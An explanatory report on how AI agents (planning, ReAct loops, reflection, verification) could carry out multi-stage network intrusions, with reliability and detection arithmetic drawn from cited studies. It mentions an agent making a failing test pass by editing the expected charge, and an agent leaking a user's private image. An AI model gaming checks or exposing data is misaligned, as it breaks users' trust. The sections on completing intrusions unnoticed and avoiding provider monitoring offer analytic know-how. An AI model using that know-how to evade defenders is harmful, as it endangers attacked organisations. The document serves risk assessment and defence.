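# AI agents in multi-stage attacks: planning, acting, reflection and verification, and how the risk differs from single prompts

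## From a single answer to an agent that works in stages

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The model selects an action, receives the result, and selects another action until it finishes or someone stops it. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and answer customers. The same design suits people who break into computer networks, because an intrusion takes many steps that depend on one another and often have to be retried. It is still unclear how much the loop adds to what a person could already do by prompting a chatbot repeatedly.

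### One answer, or a loop

The simplest way to use a language model is single-shot prompting, in which a person asks once and uses the answer. The model takes no action and receives no feedback on whether the answer worked. For example, if a programmer pastes in faulty code and asks for a repair, the model returns a new version, and the programmer has to test whether it runs.

An agent given the same fault can read the surrounding files, write a patch, run the tests, read the error message and write another patch. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, which may repeat many times before the agent gives its final output.

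An agent differs from a single-shot prompt in the results it gets from outside, not in the number of steps it takes. Reasoning alone cannot tell it that a test failed, a file is missing or a server does not answer. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without such reasoning answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model tries a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and gets it right. This is still single-shot prompting, because the model checked its guesses only against the riddle and received no new information from outside.

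To get results, the model needs tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It also needs memory, because it retains nothing between calls except what the surrounding software, called the scaffold, passes back to it. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, memory, roles and stopping rules. Some of the memory is the recent text of the session. The rest can be stored outside the model, including notes on what the agent has already examined and which ideas failed. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and found some kind of long-term memory store in 57% of them.

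Automated hacking predates LLM agents. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, point to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which machines found and exploited software flaws from end to end. They place the main shift, from static models to systems that act over long periods, after 2020, when models learned to pick up tasks from a few examples, look things up and use tools.

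Nie and colleagues found that papers use the word "agent" inconsistently, some for one model with a tool and others for a whole team of models with planners, critics and policy layers. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance and the model fills in each step. A fixed chain of prompts, each working on the output of the last, therefore falls between single-shot prompting and an agent. Anyone reading a claim about "multi-step AI" needs to check which of these the researchers built, since a fixed chain may never have interacted with any outside system.

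### The roles in a pipeline

Designers of larger systems usually divide the work among roles:

- The planner divides a goal into ordered subtasks.
- The executor carries out a subtask with tools.
- The verifier decides whether a step succeeded.
- The orchestrator tracks progress, hands subtasks to agents and collects their results.

One model can fill all four roles under different instructions. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 54 described a single agent and 46 described a system of several. In 88% of the papers, the language model both planned and acted. Only 15% used a model as a critic or verifier, which is surprisingly low because plausible-looking findings in this field are so often wrong.

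A designer can also add a human approval point, where the system waits for a person's decision, or a cap on the number of rounds. Anthropic recommends such stopping conditions, and warns that agents cost more than single calls and that their errors can compound. It advises developers to start with simple prompts and add an agent only when simpler solutions fall short. Anthropic had business customers in mind, but attackers face the same costs and compounding errors.

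### The stages of an intrusion

A typical intrusion into an organisation's network begins with reconnaissance, in which the intruder finds out which computers, programs and people the organisation has and where a weakness might lie. The intruder then gains first access, taking control of one computer or account by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. The intruder's target may well be elsewhere, so the next stage is lateral movement from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The last stage is data theft, in which the intruder collects the wanted files and gets them out of the network. Some intruders want to disrupt or destroy instead.

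Each stage depends on what the previous one produced. Reconnaissance gives the intruder a target and a likely weak point to try. First access provides a foothold inside the network, from which lateral movement starts. Lateral movement provides the rights to open the machine that holds the data. An intruder who fails at any stage has to go back and find another way.

Specialists divide the sequence into different numbers of stages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has fourteen columns, one for each kind of goal an intruder may pursue. The best-known version has seven stages and comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three security specialists at the defence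 company Lockheed Martin. They took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and applied it to intrusions. They chose the word "chain" because an intruder must get through every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

Hutchins and colleagues presented this as an advantage for defenders, but their own example shows that attackers adapt too. One group made three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of a malicious file and, on examining it, discovered a previously unknown exploit (a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw). In March the intruders used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, and got past the defences that had worked in December, but another defence stopped them. By June the defenders had added protection at most of the stages. Both sides tried something, looked at the result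 and adjusted, which is the same loop an agent runs, except that here people carried it out over months.

Multi-stage attacks also took a lot of human effort. Hutchins and colleagues described intruders working manually once they had broken in. The NCSC wrote in 2016 that normally only the most motivated attackers had the persistence for attacks in several stages, and that they frequently relied on tools anyone could find online. If that is right, most attackers were held back mainly by a lack of persistence rather than a lack of tools, and a working agent loop would let them persist with less effort.

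With single-shot prompting, a person has to connect the stages of an attack by asking for help, trying it, working out what happened and asking again. An agent can do this itself. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that people were still doing much of this work. Humans set the strategy, broke operations into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI went wrong. One AI developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, but nobody had reported a real attack that ran from end to end without people. Bengio and colleagues attributed this to agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were and failing to recover from simple errors. Tests later in 2026 showed that AI could do more than they had judged when they wrote that it could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. The failures they listed are still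 useful to know because an agent has to overcome them to complete a multi-stage attack.

### Misuse, and harm nobody asked for

A person misuses a system by directing it to do harm, as when a criminal sets an agent to break into a hospital's network. An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues class this as malfunction, which means that a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. In their example, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

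The two cases differ in what somebody wanted, not in the damage. The difference may not show in the agent's actions either, because a record of an agent copying files it should not have touched could look the same in both.

Prompt injection is a borderline case, because the person who intends the harm is not the one running the agent. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read, and the agent then acts against its own user. Xu and colleagues treat this as a problem of the agent's own security, and separately discuss agents that people use for attack or defence. Multi-stage attacks mostly raise the problem of agents used for attack, because the attacker runs the whole pipeline.

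The distinction between misuse and malfunction matters because we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. Researchers who order an agent to break into a practice network learn what it can do under orders, but not how often an agent would do this unasked. The remedies also differ. To counter misuse, a company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Giving an agent few permissions limits the damage from malfunction, but does not stop an attacker who sets the permissions himself.

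### The question, and what could answer it

Chaining stages together may change the likelihood of harm, its scale, the resources it requires or its detectability, compared with single-shot prompting. Likelihood is the chance that an attempt reaches its goal. Scale is the number of targets that one person or group can take on. Resources are money, time and skill, and lack of skill is the main obstacle for many would-be attackers. Detectability is the chance that the AI provider or the victim notices in time to act.

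A pipeline could fail more often than a skilled person and still increase total harm if each attempt costs almost nothing.

Moving from a single prompt to a pipeline changes several things at once. The pipeline divides the task, gives the model tools, returns results to it, and uses much more computation. A study that makes all these changes together can show that the pipeline does better without showing which changes are responsible.

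Theory can predict the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it occurs, for example how quickly small chances of failure add up over many steps, but the actual chances have to be measured. Researchers do this with controlled comparisons, giving the same model the same tasks and changing only the scaffold. This is the cleanest way to isolate what the loop contributes, though the tasks are usually small and have a clear right answer.

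A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence, comes closer to a real attack and can show whether an agent gets through a whole chain of stages. Bengio and colleagues note that most cyber evaluations have tested isolated skills, and that skill in one setting may not carry over to another. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved no challenges in a professional one. Test scores can be too high if the answers were in the model's training data, or too low if the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance.

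A model that is capable of carrying out an attack may still refuse to do so. Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down a harmful task, including one split into harmless-looking pieces. Detection tests measure whether a monitor can recognise those pieces as parts of one attack. Trials with people measure what tests on a simulated network cannot, such as how often a person falls for an automated deception. Uplift studies, a related design, compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

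Real attacks are another source of evidence. A detailed case report can prove that a kind of attack is possible, but not how common it is, and when the account comes from a single company, outsiders can check only what that company chose to publish. Counts of observed attacks cover more ground but don't establish the cause of a change. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from defenders getting better at spotting attacks that were already happening.

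## How the loop works: acting, planning, reflection and verification

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A programmer writes a test that places an order for exactly £50 and checks that delivery is free. The test fails because the program charges £4, so the programmer asks an agent to fix the program. The agent can search the code, edit files and run the tests. Even this small job can call for everything that designers build into larger agents.

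### Acting: the ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the cycle that most agents still follow in some form. The model writes a short piece of reasoning in ordinary language, called a thought, and then names an action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result as text, called an observation. Then the cycle repeats.

In the shop example, the agent's first thought might be that it needs to find where the program calculates delivery charges. Its action is to search the code, and its observation is a file with a rule that makes delivery free for orders of "more than £50". The agent next thinks that the rule should include £50 itself, so it edits the line and runs the test. The test still fails, with a charge of £4. The failure is now in the agent's transcript, so it can look for another cause.

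The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold adds each new thought, action and observation to a running transcript and sends the whole transcript back at every step. Yao and colleagues write the agent's context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model chooses its next action based on cₜ.

They widened what counts as an action. Besides acting on the outside world, for example by editing a file, the model may produce any piece of language as a thought. Such a thought changes nothing outside and brings back no observation, but it adds to the context that later choices can draw on. A note such as "rule corrected, test not yet run" helps the model at the next step much as a to-do list helps a person who keeps getting interrupted.

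For most of their tests, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, one to six human-written worked examples rather than training it. They compared the full cycle with reasoning alone and with acting alone.

| Task | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Fever: checking claims against Wikipedia | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
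| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text game (best prompt) | not tested | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop: finding and buying a product that fits a request | not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% |

ReAct, which combines reasoning with acting, did better than acting alone on all four tasks. Without reasoning, the model often failed to break a household task into smaller goals, or lost track of what it had already done. Reasoning alone came closer to ReAct's results and did slightly better on HotpotQA, where the search tool was deliberately limited to returning the opening sentences of an article.

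To see why reasoning alone and ReAct failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA attempts, half from each method. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. In 47% of ReAct's failures the model reasoned badly, sometimes repeating the same thought and action, and in another 23% the search returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best. When ReAct ran out of steps, the system used the most common answer from 21 attempts at reasoning alone, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%.

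The model needed more than feedback from the environment. In one version of the ALFWorld test, the researchers limited the model's thoughts to its observations and what it still had to do for its current goal. Success fell from 71% to 53%, as the model misjudged when it had finished a subtask and which one came next.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation of the gains, attributing them instead to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. If that is right, the 2022 model was partly imitating its examples, and interleaving thoughts with actions contributed less than was thought. The objection does not apply to the observations, though, which the model needs however it reasons.

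### Memory and summaries

By the twentieth action, the transcript of the shop repair may contain several whole files and pages of test output, and the scaffold sends all of it with every call. This costs money, and the transcript cannot keep growing indefinitely because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window).

Designers deal with this by shortening the transcript or storing part of it elsewhere. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that automate penetration testing, an authorised simulated attack that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. Many of these systems include a summariser, which condenses long histories and wordy tool output. Some use a separate agent for this, while others leave it to the executor or planner.

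Of 100 papers on security agents in general, Nie and colleagues found 60 that describe keeping the state of the task in the prompt and 35 that describe summarising or compressing what the agent reads. Seven describe temporary notes kept outside the prompt. For instance, one agent that looks for bugs in compiled programs records which parts it has explored and checks that record before choosing where to look next. Ten papers describe a knowledge graph, which stores items and the relations between them.

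A summary can leave out a detail the agent needs later. If the summariser writes "delivery rule corrected" and omits that the test still reported £4, the agent starts its next step from a false record. An agent that loses an early finding must rediscover it or continue without it. Peng and colleagues identify memory management as a key factor in how well penetration-testing agents perform.

### Planning: fixed or revised, alone or delegated

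The simplest agents have no separate plan. They use each thought to choose the next action, and the transcript is the only record of where the work is heading. For longer jobs, designers often add an explicit plan and must decide whether the agent may change it.

A fixed plan for the shop repair might be to find the rule, correct it, run the test and report. This plan is predictable and gives the model few chances to deviate, but if the test fails after the correction, the only step left is to report the failure. It would count as a workflow under Anthropic's guide for developers. Peng and colleagues describe a penetration-testing system of this type with three stages, each passing its findings to the next. They warn that without a way to go back, an error at one step carries into all the later ones.

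An agent that can revise its plan would respond to the failed test by adding a step, such as searching for other places that calculate delivery charges. Several designs allow this while still imposing some order:

- In a finite state machine, the designer names the stages and writes rules for moving between them, for example "if the test fails, return to the search".
- In a tree, the agent lists several possible causes as branches, marks each as open, finished or failed, and goes back to another branch when one fails.
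- In a graph, the agent also records which tasks depend on which, so it can see what it is able to start now.

More structure can also create problems. Peng and colleagues note that a discovery on one branch of a tree does not easily reach the others. If a test run shows that the shop stores prices in pence, an agent working on another branch may never learn it. Information spreads more easily through a graph, but a fact the model has invented can spread too and distort everything planned from it.

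Most published security agents now revise their plans as they work. Nie and colleagues found that 80 of the 100 papers describe agents that change their next steps in response to results. Only four describe an agent that explicitly returns to an earlier choice after a failure, and 16 do not explain their planning clearly enough to classify.

The other choice is whether one model does everything or a planner delegates. In the shop example, a planner could ask an executor to find every place that calculates a delivery charge. The executor might read forty files and report back two names. The planner then has only those names in its context, which leaves it room to keep track of the whole job.

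The planner also depends on what the executor reports. If the executor finds the checkout page's own copy of the rule but leaves it out as a duplicate, that information never reaches the planner. Peng and colleagues mention this loss of information between agents as a weakness of delegation, and warn that a planner that makes something up can send the whole system down the wrong path. Some systems fix the order in which agents take over from each other, while others let a lead agent pick the specialist for each task. The second arrangement adapts better to surprises but relies more on the lead agent's judgement.

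It can be hard to tell from a paper's labels which design it describes. Peng and colleagues cite a system whose makers call it a single agent, although it contains a separate summariser, a role that other research groups count as an agent.

### Reflection: turning a failure into a lesson

An agent can revise its plan and still waste a whole attempt. Suppose it rewrites the delivery rule five ways and reaches its action limit with the test still failing. A bare "fail" doesn't show which of its thirty actions was the mistake. If the scaffold simply restarts the agent, the agent may well do the same thing again.

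*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a step between attempts. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a short lesson on what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold stores the lesson, resets the task and adds the lesson to the prompt for the next attempt. In the shop example, the lesson might read: "I kept changing the rule in the delivery file, but the test goes through the checkout page, which has its own copy. Find every copy before editing."

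All the learning here is in a few sentences that a person could read or delete, and the model does not change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model's internal numbers over many trials. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only the last one to three lessons because the models of the time could take in little text.

They tested the method on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks that Yao and colleagues had used. With reflection, a ReAct agent completed 130 of them over 12 rounds of attempts. Without reflection, the agent could also retry failed tasks, but it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. Reflection gave an advantage of about 22 percentage points, so retrying alone cannot explain the whole gain. In one common failure, the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up and carried on for many steps. Reflection eliminated almost all of these cases.

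Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written lesson adds anything to the raw record. On HotpotQA questions, they gave one version of the agent only the transcript of its last attempt and another version both the transcript and the reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the full method solved 91%, compared with 80% for a single answer from GPT-4, then the leading model.

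Reflection did not always help. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that need a lot of exploration. A failed search for a nightstand shows that the search terms were wrong, but reveals little about which terms would have worked. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection. A model must be able to diagnose its own mistake for reflection to improve its next attempt.

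These results come from early models, and newer ones would do far better on most of the tasks, but developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent for household devices that also holds up to three lessons. Its evaluator scores the record after every action rather than at the end of an attempt.

### Verification: an outside check or the model's own judgement

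Reflection starts only after a check has detected a failure. In the shop example, the test is an outside check because its result doesn't depend on what the model expects. The alternative is to ask the model whether the repair looks correct, but it can misjudge the repair for the same reason it got the repair wrong. If it overlooked the checkout page's copy of the rule while editing, it will probably overlook it again while reviewing.

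Shinn and colleagues tested reflection with and without tests on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. Adding reflection without tests lowered the score to 52%, adding tests without reflection left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. With only 50 problems, each of these gaps amounts to four programs, so the exact sizes mean little. But the direction makes sense, because without tests the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and damaged working code.

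The model wrote the tests in that experiment itself, and the computer only ran them, so they fall somewhere between an outside check and self-judgement. A model that has misunderstood the task can write a test with the same misunderstanding. On HumanEval in Python, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. On MBPP, the full method scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of a single answer.

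A false pass is worse than a false failure because the agent stops and reports success with a wrong program. When a correct program fails a badly written test, the agent loses some time but may notice that the test is at fault.

Security agents make this mistake too. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems on practice targets, each hiding a "flag", a string of characters that proves the agent got in. Eight of the 13 reported a false flag on at least one target. Some mistook a similarly formatted string for the flag, and others stopped early because the scaffold misclassified the result. Switching to stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not eliminate the problem. A scoring system that compares the string with the true flag would reject the false ones, but an agent that relies on its own judgement would wrongly conclude that it had succeeded.

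Outside checks also have gaps. The shop agent could make the test pass without fixing the shop's program, either by changing the expected charge to £4 or by adding a special rule for orders of exactly £50. A check covers only what its designer thought to measure, and an agent that tries many times has many chances to find what the check leaves out.

Only some steps of an intrusion come with an outside check on whether they worked. When an attacker tries a password, the login result shows whether it is correct, so no separate verifier is needed. It is much harder to establish whether a stolen file is valuable or whether the defenders have noticed the attack. The loop should therefore help an attacker most where the target's own response reveals success or failure.

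### How often security agents use each role

Nie and colleagues counted the roles that the 100 papers in their review assign to parts of a system. The papers cover defence as well as attack, and one system can have several roles.

| Role | What it does | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Interprets evidence | 93 |
| Executor | Carries out subtasks with tools | 92 |
| Planner | Produces the plan | 74 |
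| Orchestrator | Coordinates agents and assigns subtasks | 18 |
| Verifier or tester | Checks whether a result is valid | 14 |
| Reporter | Writes up findings for people | 11 |
| Exploit developer | Works on attack steps | 7 |
| Critic or judge | Gives a second opinion | 6 |
| Patch generator | Writes repairs | 6 |

Three papers describe both a verifier and a critic, so 17 describe at least one of the two, compared with 74 that describe a planner. The true share of agents that check their work is probably higher, because Nie and colleagues recorded only what a paper explicitly describes, and an executor that runs a test is verifying something even if the paper doesn't call it a verifier. Even so, researchers have put much more effort into getting agents to act than into checking whether the actions worked. People rarely do this checking either, as only five papers describe a system that needs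 human input at particular points, such as approving an uncertain action.

The number of systems counted as using reflection depends heavily on how it is defined. Nie and colleagues found ten papers that describe reflection or self-criticism as a way of reasoning, and only two that use Reflexion in the narrow sense, where the agent writes lessons for later attempts. But they found 42 that describe agents revising their stored information or plans after feedback. Peng and colleagues defined reflection broadly, as any part of a system that assesses results and adjusts the plan, and found it in 12 of the 14 multi-agent designs they tabulated. The planning agent also did the reflecting in ten of those 12, and a separate agent did it in the other two.

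Nie and colleagues counted only 15 of the 100 papers as using ReAct, because they included papers that describe their reasoning that way and did not infer the method from the use of tools in a loop. Peng and colleagues found that the vast majority of the penetration-testing systems they studied use the ReAct cycle to choose individual steps, whatever larger plan the systems follow.

### Roles that moved into the model

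Many of these roles compensated for weak models. In 2023, a model that planned a long job, wrote exact commands and read pages of output in one transcript soon ran out of context or lost track of the task. Dividing the work gave each model call less to handle. Peng and colleagues report that stronger models have eased the shortage of context that multi-agent designs were meant to solve, and that single-agent designs are becoming more common.

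Models have changed in how they are trained as well as in size. In an early example from 2022, Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts. On HotpotQA, the trained model with 62 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) beat every method that prompted the 540-billion-parameter version. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and correct themselves. Peng and colleagues describe one penetration-testing project that applies such training to a single model instead of adding separate critics.

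A general coding agent given the shop's failing test now does most of this in one loop. The model drafts a plan in its reasoning before it acts and changes its approach when the test fails, without a separate planner or reflection step. Peng and colleagues also ran two commercial coding agents with simple instructions on the practice targets, and the agents outscored most of the purpose-built systems.

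Models that reason better still need a scaffold to supply the tools, the limits and any human approval points, but coding agents come with these parts ready-made. In 2023, someone who wanted a multi-stage pipeline needed the skill to build and connect the planner, executor and summariser. By 2026, much of that work was already done in products that anyone could buy, for honest or dishonest purposes.

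## The theoretical case for higher or lower risk

Ready-made agents make a pipeline easy to obtain, but it might be no more dangerous than a patient person using a chatbot. The arguments on both sides depend mainly on how reliable each step is, how well the agent recognises a failed step and how visible its failures are to others. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters.

### Arguments that a pipeline is riskier

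An agent carries out attack steps itself, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until somebody understands it, adapts it to the situation and carries it out, which is where many would-be attackers get stuck.

An agent can also recover from its own errors, though not often enough for this argument to hold. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software engineering agents often recovered without noticing the mistake themselves, because feedback from the environment exposed it. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got less feedback, and stayed stuck. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) restarted computer-use agents from the middle of runs they had already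 failed. Without hints, the strongest models rescued fewer than a quarter of these runs, though choosing failed runs meant testing each model on cases it found hard.

Skilled labour is expensive, and an agent replaces some of it. If agents do 80–90% of the work, as one AI developer reported of an attack in 2025, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Staffing still limits the number of operations until agents do all the work. The effect also depends on which work the agent takes over, since speeding up a stage that was already cheap changes little. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses records of real intrusions and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that hold attackers back most.

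One person can run many copies of an agent at once. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This helps an attacker who will accept any victim much more than one with a particular target, because copies attacking the same target are likely to meet the same obstacle.

### Arguments that it is less risky

An intruder has to get through every stage of an attack, so more stages mean more places to fail. This applies both to an AI agent and to a person who carries out the same intrusion by hand with a chatbot's advice. The number of stages therefore makes the agent less likely to succeed than the person only if the agent is less reliable at each stage.

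Running an agent also costs more than generating a single answer. With a budget B, the expected number of successes is B × p / c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. A pipeline that succeeds a tenth as often as a skilled person, at a hundredth of the cost per attempt, produces ten times as many successes for the same money. A high failure rate is therefore not enough to conclude that the risk is low; we also need to know the cost of each attempt.

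Long operations give defenders more chances to notice an intruder. The security specialist Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, wrote that the chance of discovery rises as an incident spreads to more systems. He contrasted this with the defenders' common complaint that an intruder needs only one victim while they must protect everyone. An agent may also reveal more to the AI provider than a person asking a chatbot separate questions would, because it sends the provider's model the record of the whole operation rather than fragments. An attacker can avoid this by running a downloaded model on his own computers.

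Detecting an attack helps only if defenders do it in time to respond. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what agents can do, notes that AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so an agent could finish an attack before anyone has read the alert.

### Twenty steps at 90%

Suppose an agent prepares an office's monthly expenses claim in 20 steps, such as finding a receipt, reading the total and entering it in a spreadsheet. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The claim is right only if all 20 steps are right, and nothing later repairs an earlier mistake.

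| Design | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 0.9 | 0.9²⁰ = 12% |
| Up to three attempts, perfect verifier | 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 | 0.999²⁰ = 98% |
| Up to three attempts, verifier passes half of all failures | 0.9 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05²) = 0.94725 | 0.94725²⁰ = 34% |
| Unlimited attempts, same faulty verifier | 0.9 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.94737 | 0.94737²⁰ = 34% |

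With a perfect verifier, a step fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens one time in a thousand. The faulty verifier accepts all good work and half of the bad work. Of every 100 first attempts, 90 are right, 5 are wrong but accepted, and 5 are wrong, rejected and retried. The accepted mistakes are never corrected, so allowing unlimited attempts instead of three raises the result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

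The gap between 98% and 34% comes entirely from the verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in practice. They had models write many solutions to programming problems, kept those that passed a basic set of tests, and checked them against a much fuller set. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the basic tests. Some did so often enough that no number of retries could match a single answer from a stronger model. When the researchers penalized each accepted mistake, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

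Models are often overconfident when they check their own work. This limits an attacker's pipeline too, except where the target's response shows whether a step worked.

### Retries and the chance that someone notices

Now suppose someone has a 2% chance of noticing something odd at each step, again independently. The chance that nobody notices anything in 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that someone does is about 33%.

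Retries raise this figure because each one is another action that someone might notice. With up to three attempts and a perfect verifier, the agent makes an average of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 attempts per step, or about 22 in all. If every attempt carries the same 2% risk, the chance that someone notices rises to 36%. If the agent needed all three attempts at every step, it would make 60 attempts, and the chance would be 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰).

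An attacker might accept a slightly higher risk of detection for a much higher chance of completion. With one attempt per step, the chance of finishing correctly and unnoticed is (0.9 × 0.98)²⁰, or 8%. With up to three attempts and a perfect verifier, it is (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.98² + 0.009 × 0.98³)²⁰, or 63%. The three terms are the chances of succeeding unnoticed on the first, second and third attempt.

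This result holds only if failed attempts are no easier to detect than successful ones. In computer networks they often are easier to detect, since a series of failed logins is a standard trigger for an alarm. If every failed attempt exposed the agent, retries would add nothing and the figure would stay at 8%. Defenders therefore gain a lot from making failures easier to detect, even if they cannot make them more frequent.

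The chances of detection at each step may not be independent either. Suppose one network in three has good monitoring, with a 6% chance of detection per step, and the others have none. The average is still 2% per step, but someone notices in only 24% of 20-step runs, and retries can't raise that above a third. Running copies in parallel makes detection more likely if one provider sees them all. Twenty runs of 20 steps give the provider 400 chances to detect the attack, and at 2% each it would almost certainly do so at least once.

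### The half-life model

How long a chain can an agent complete? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a formula under the same assumptions as the one-attempt calculation. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length at which overall success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 90% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability, the chain can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. The last improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain ten times longer. The argument that long chains fail can therefore weaken quickly as models improve, and the cyber tasks that models complete have been getting longer.

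Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person needs for the task instead. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means that its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same however far it has come. Success then halves over a fixed length, like a radioactive substance decaying:

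S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The model also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of T₅₀. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that produced the data, found that it was only a quarter to a sixth of T₅₀. This discrepancy was an early sign that the hazard might not be constant.

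Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. He found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis. With κ = 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as T₅₀ and 84% of tasks a tenth as long as T₅₀, compared with 25% and 93% under the half-life model. An intrusion that survived its early stages would then be more likely to finish than the half-life model suggests.

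Ord may have conceded too much. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that we cannot tell from these curves whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 80%. The agent completes 51% of ten-step tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete 26% of 20-step tasks, but it completes 41%, because nearly all the tasks that survive the first ten steps are easy. The agent appears to get safer as it goes, although its risk per step never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

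Another explanation for the curves does not involve chains. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's 2025 paper, treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, comparable to a chess player's rating. On this account, an agent fails at long tasks because they are harder, and dividing them into stages would help only if the stages were easier.

### Whether steps are independent

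Researchers can't determine from curves of overall success how steps affect one another, so they have examined the steps directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

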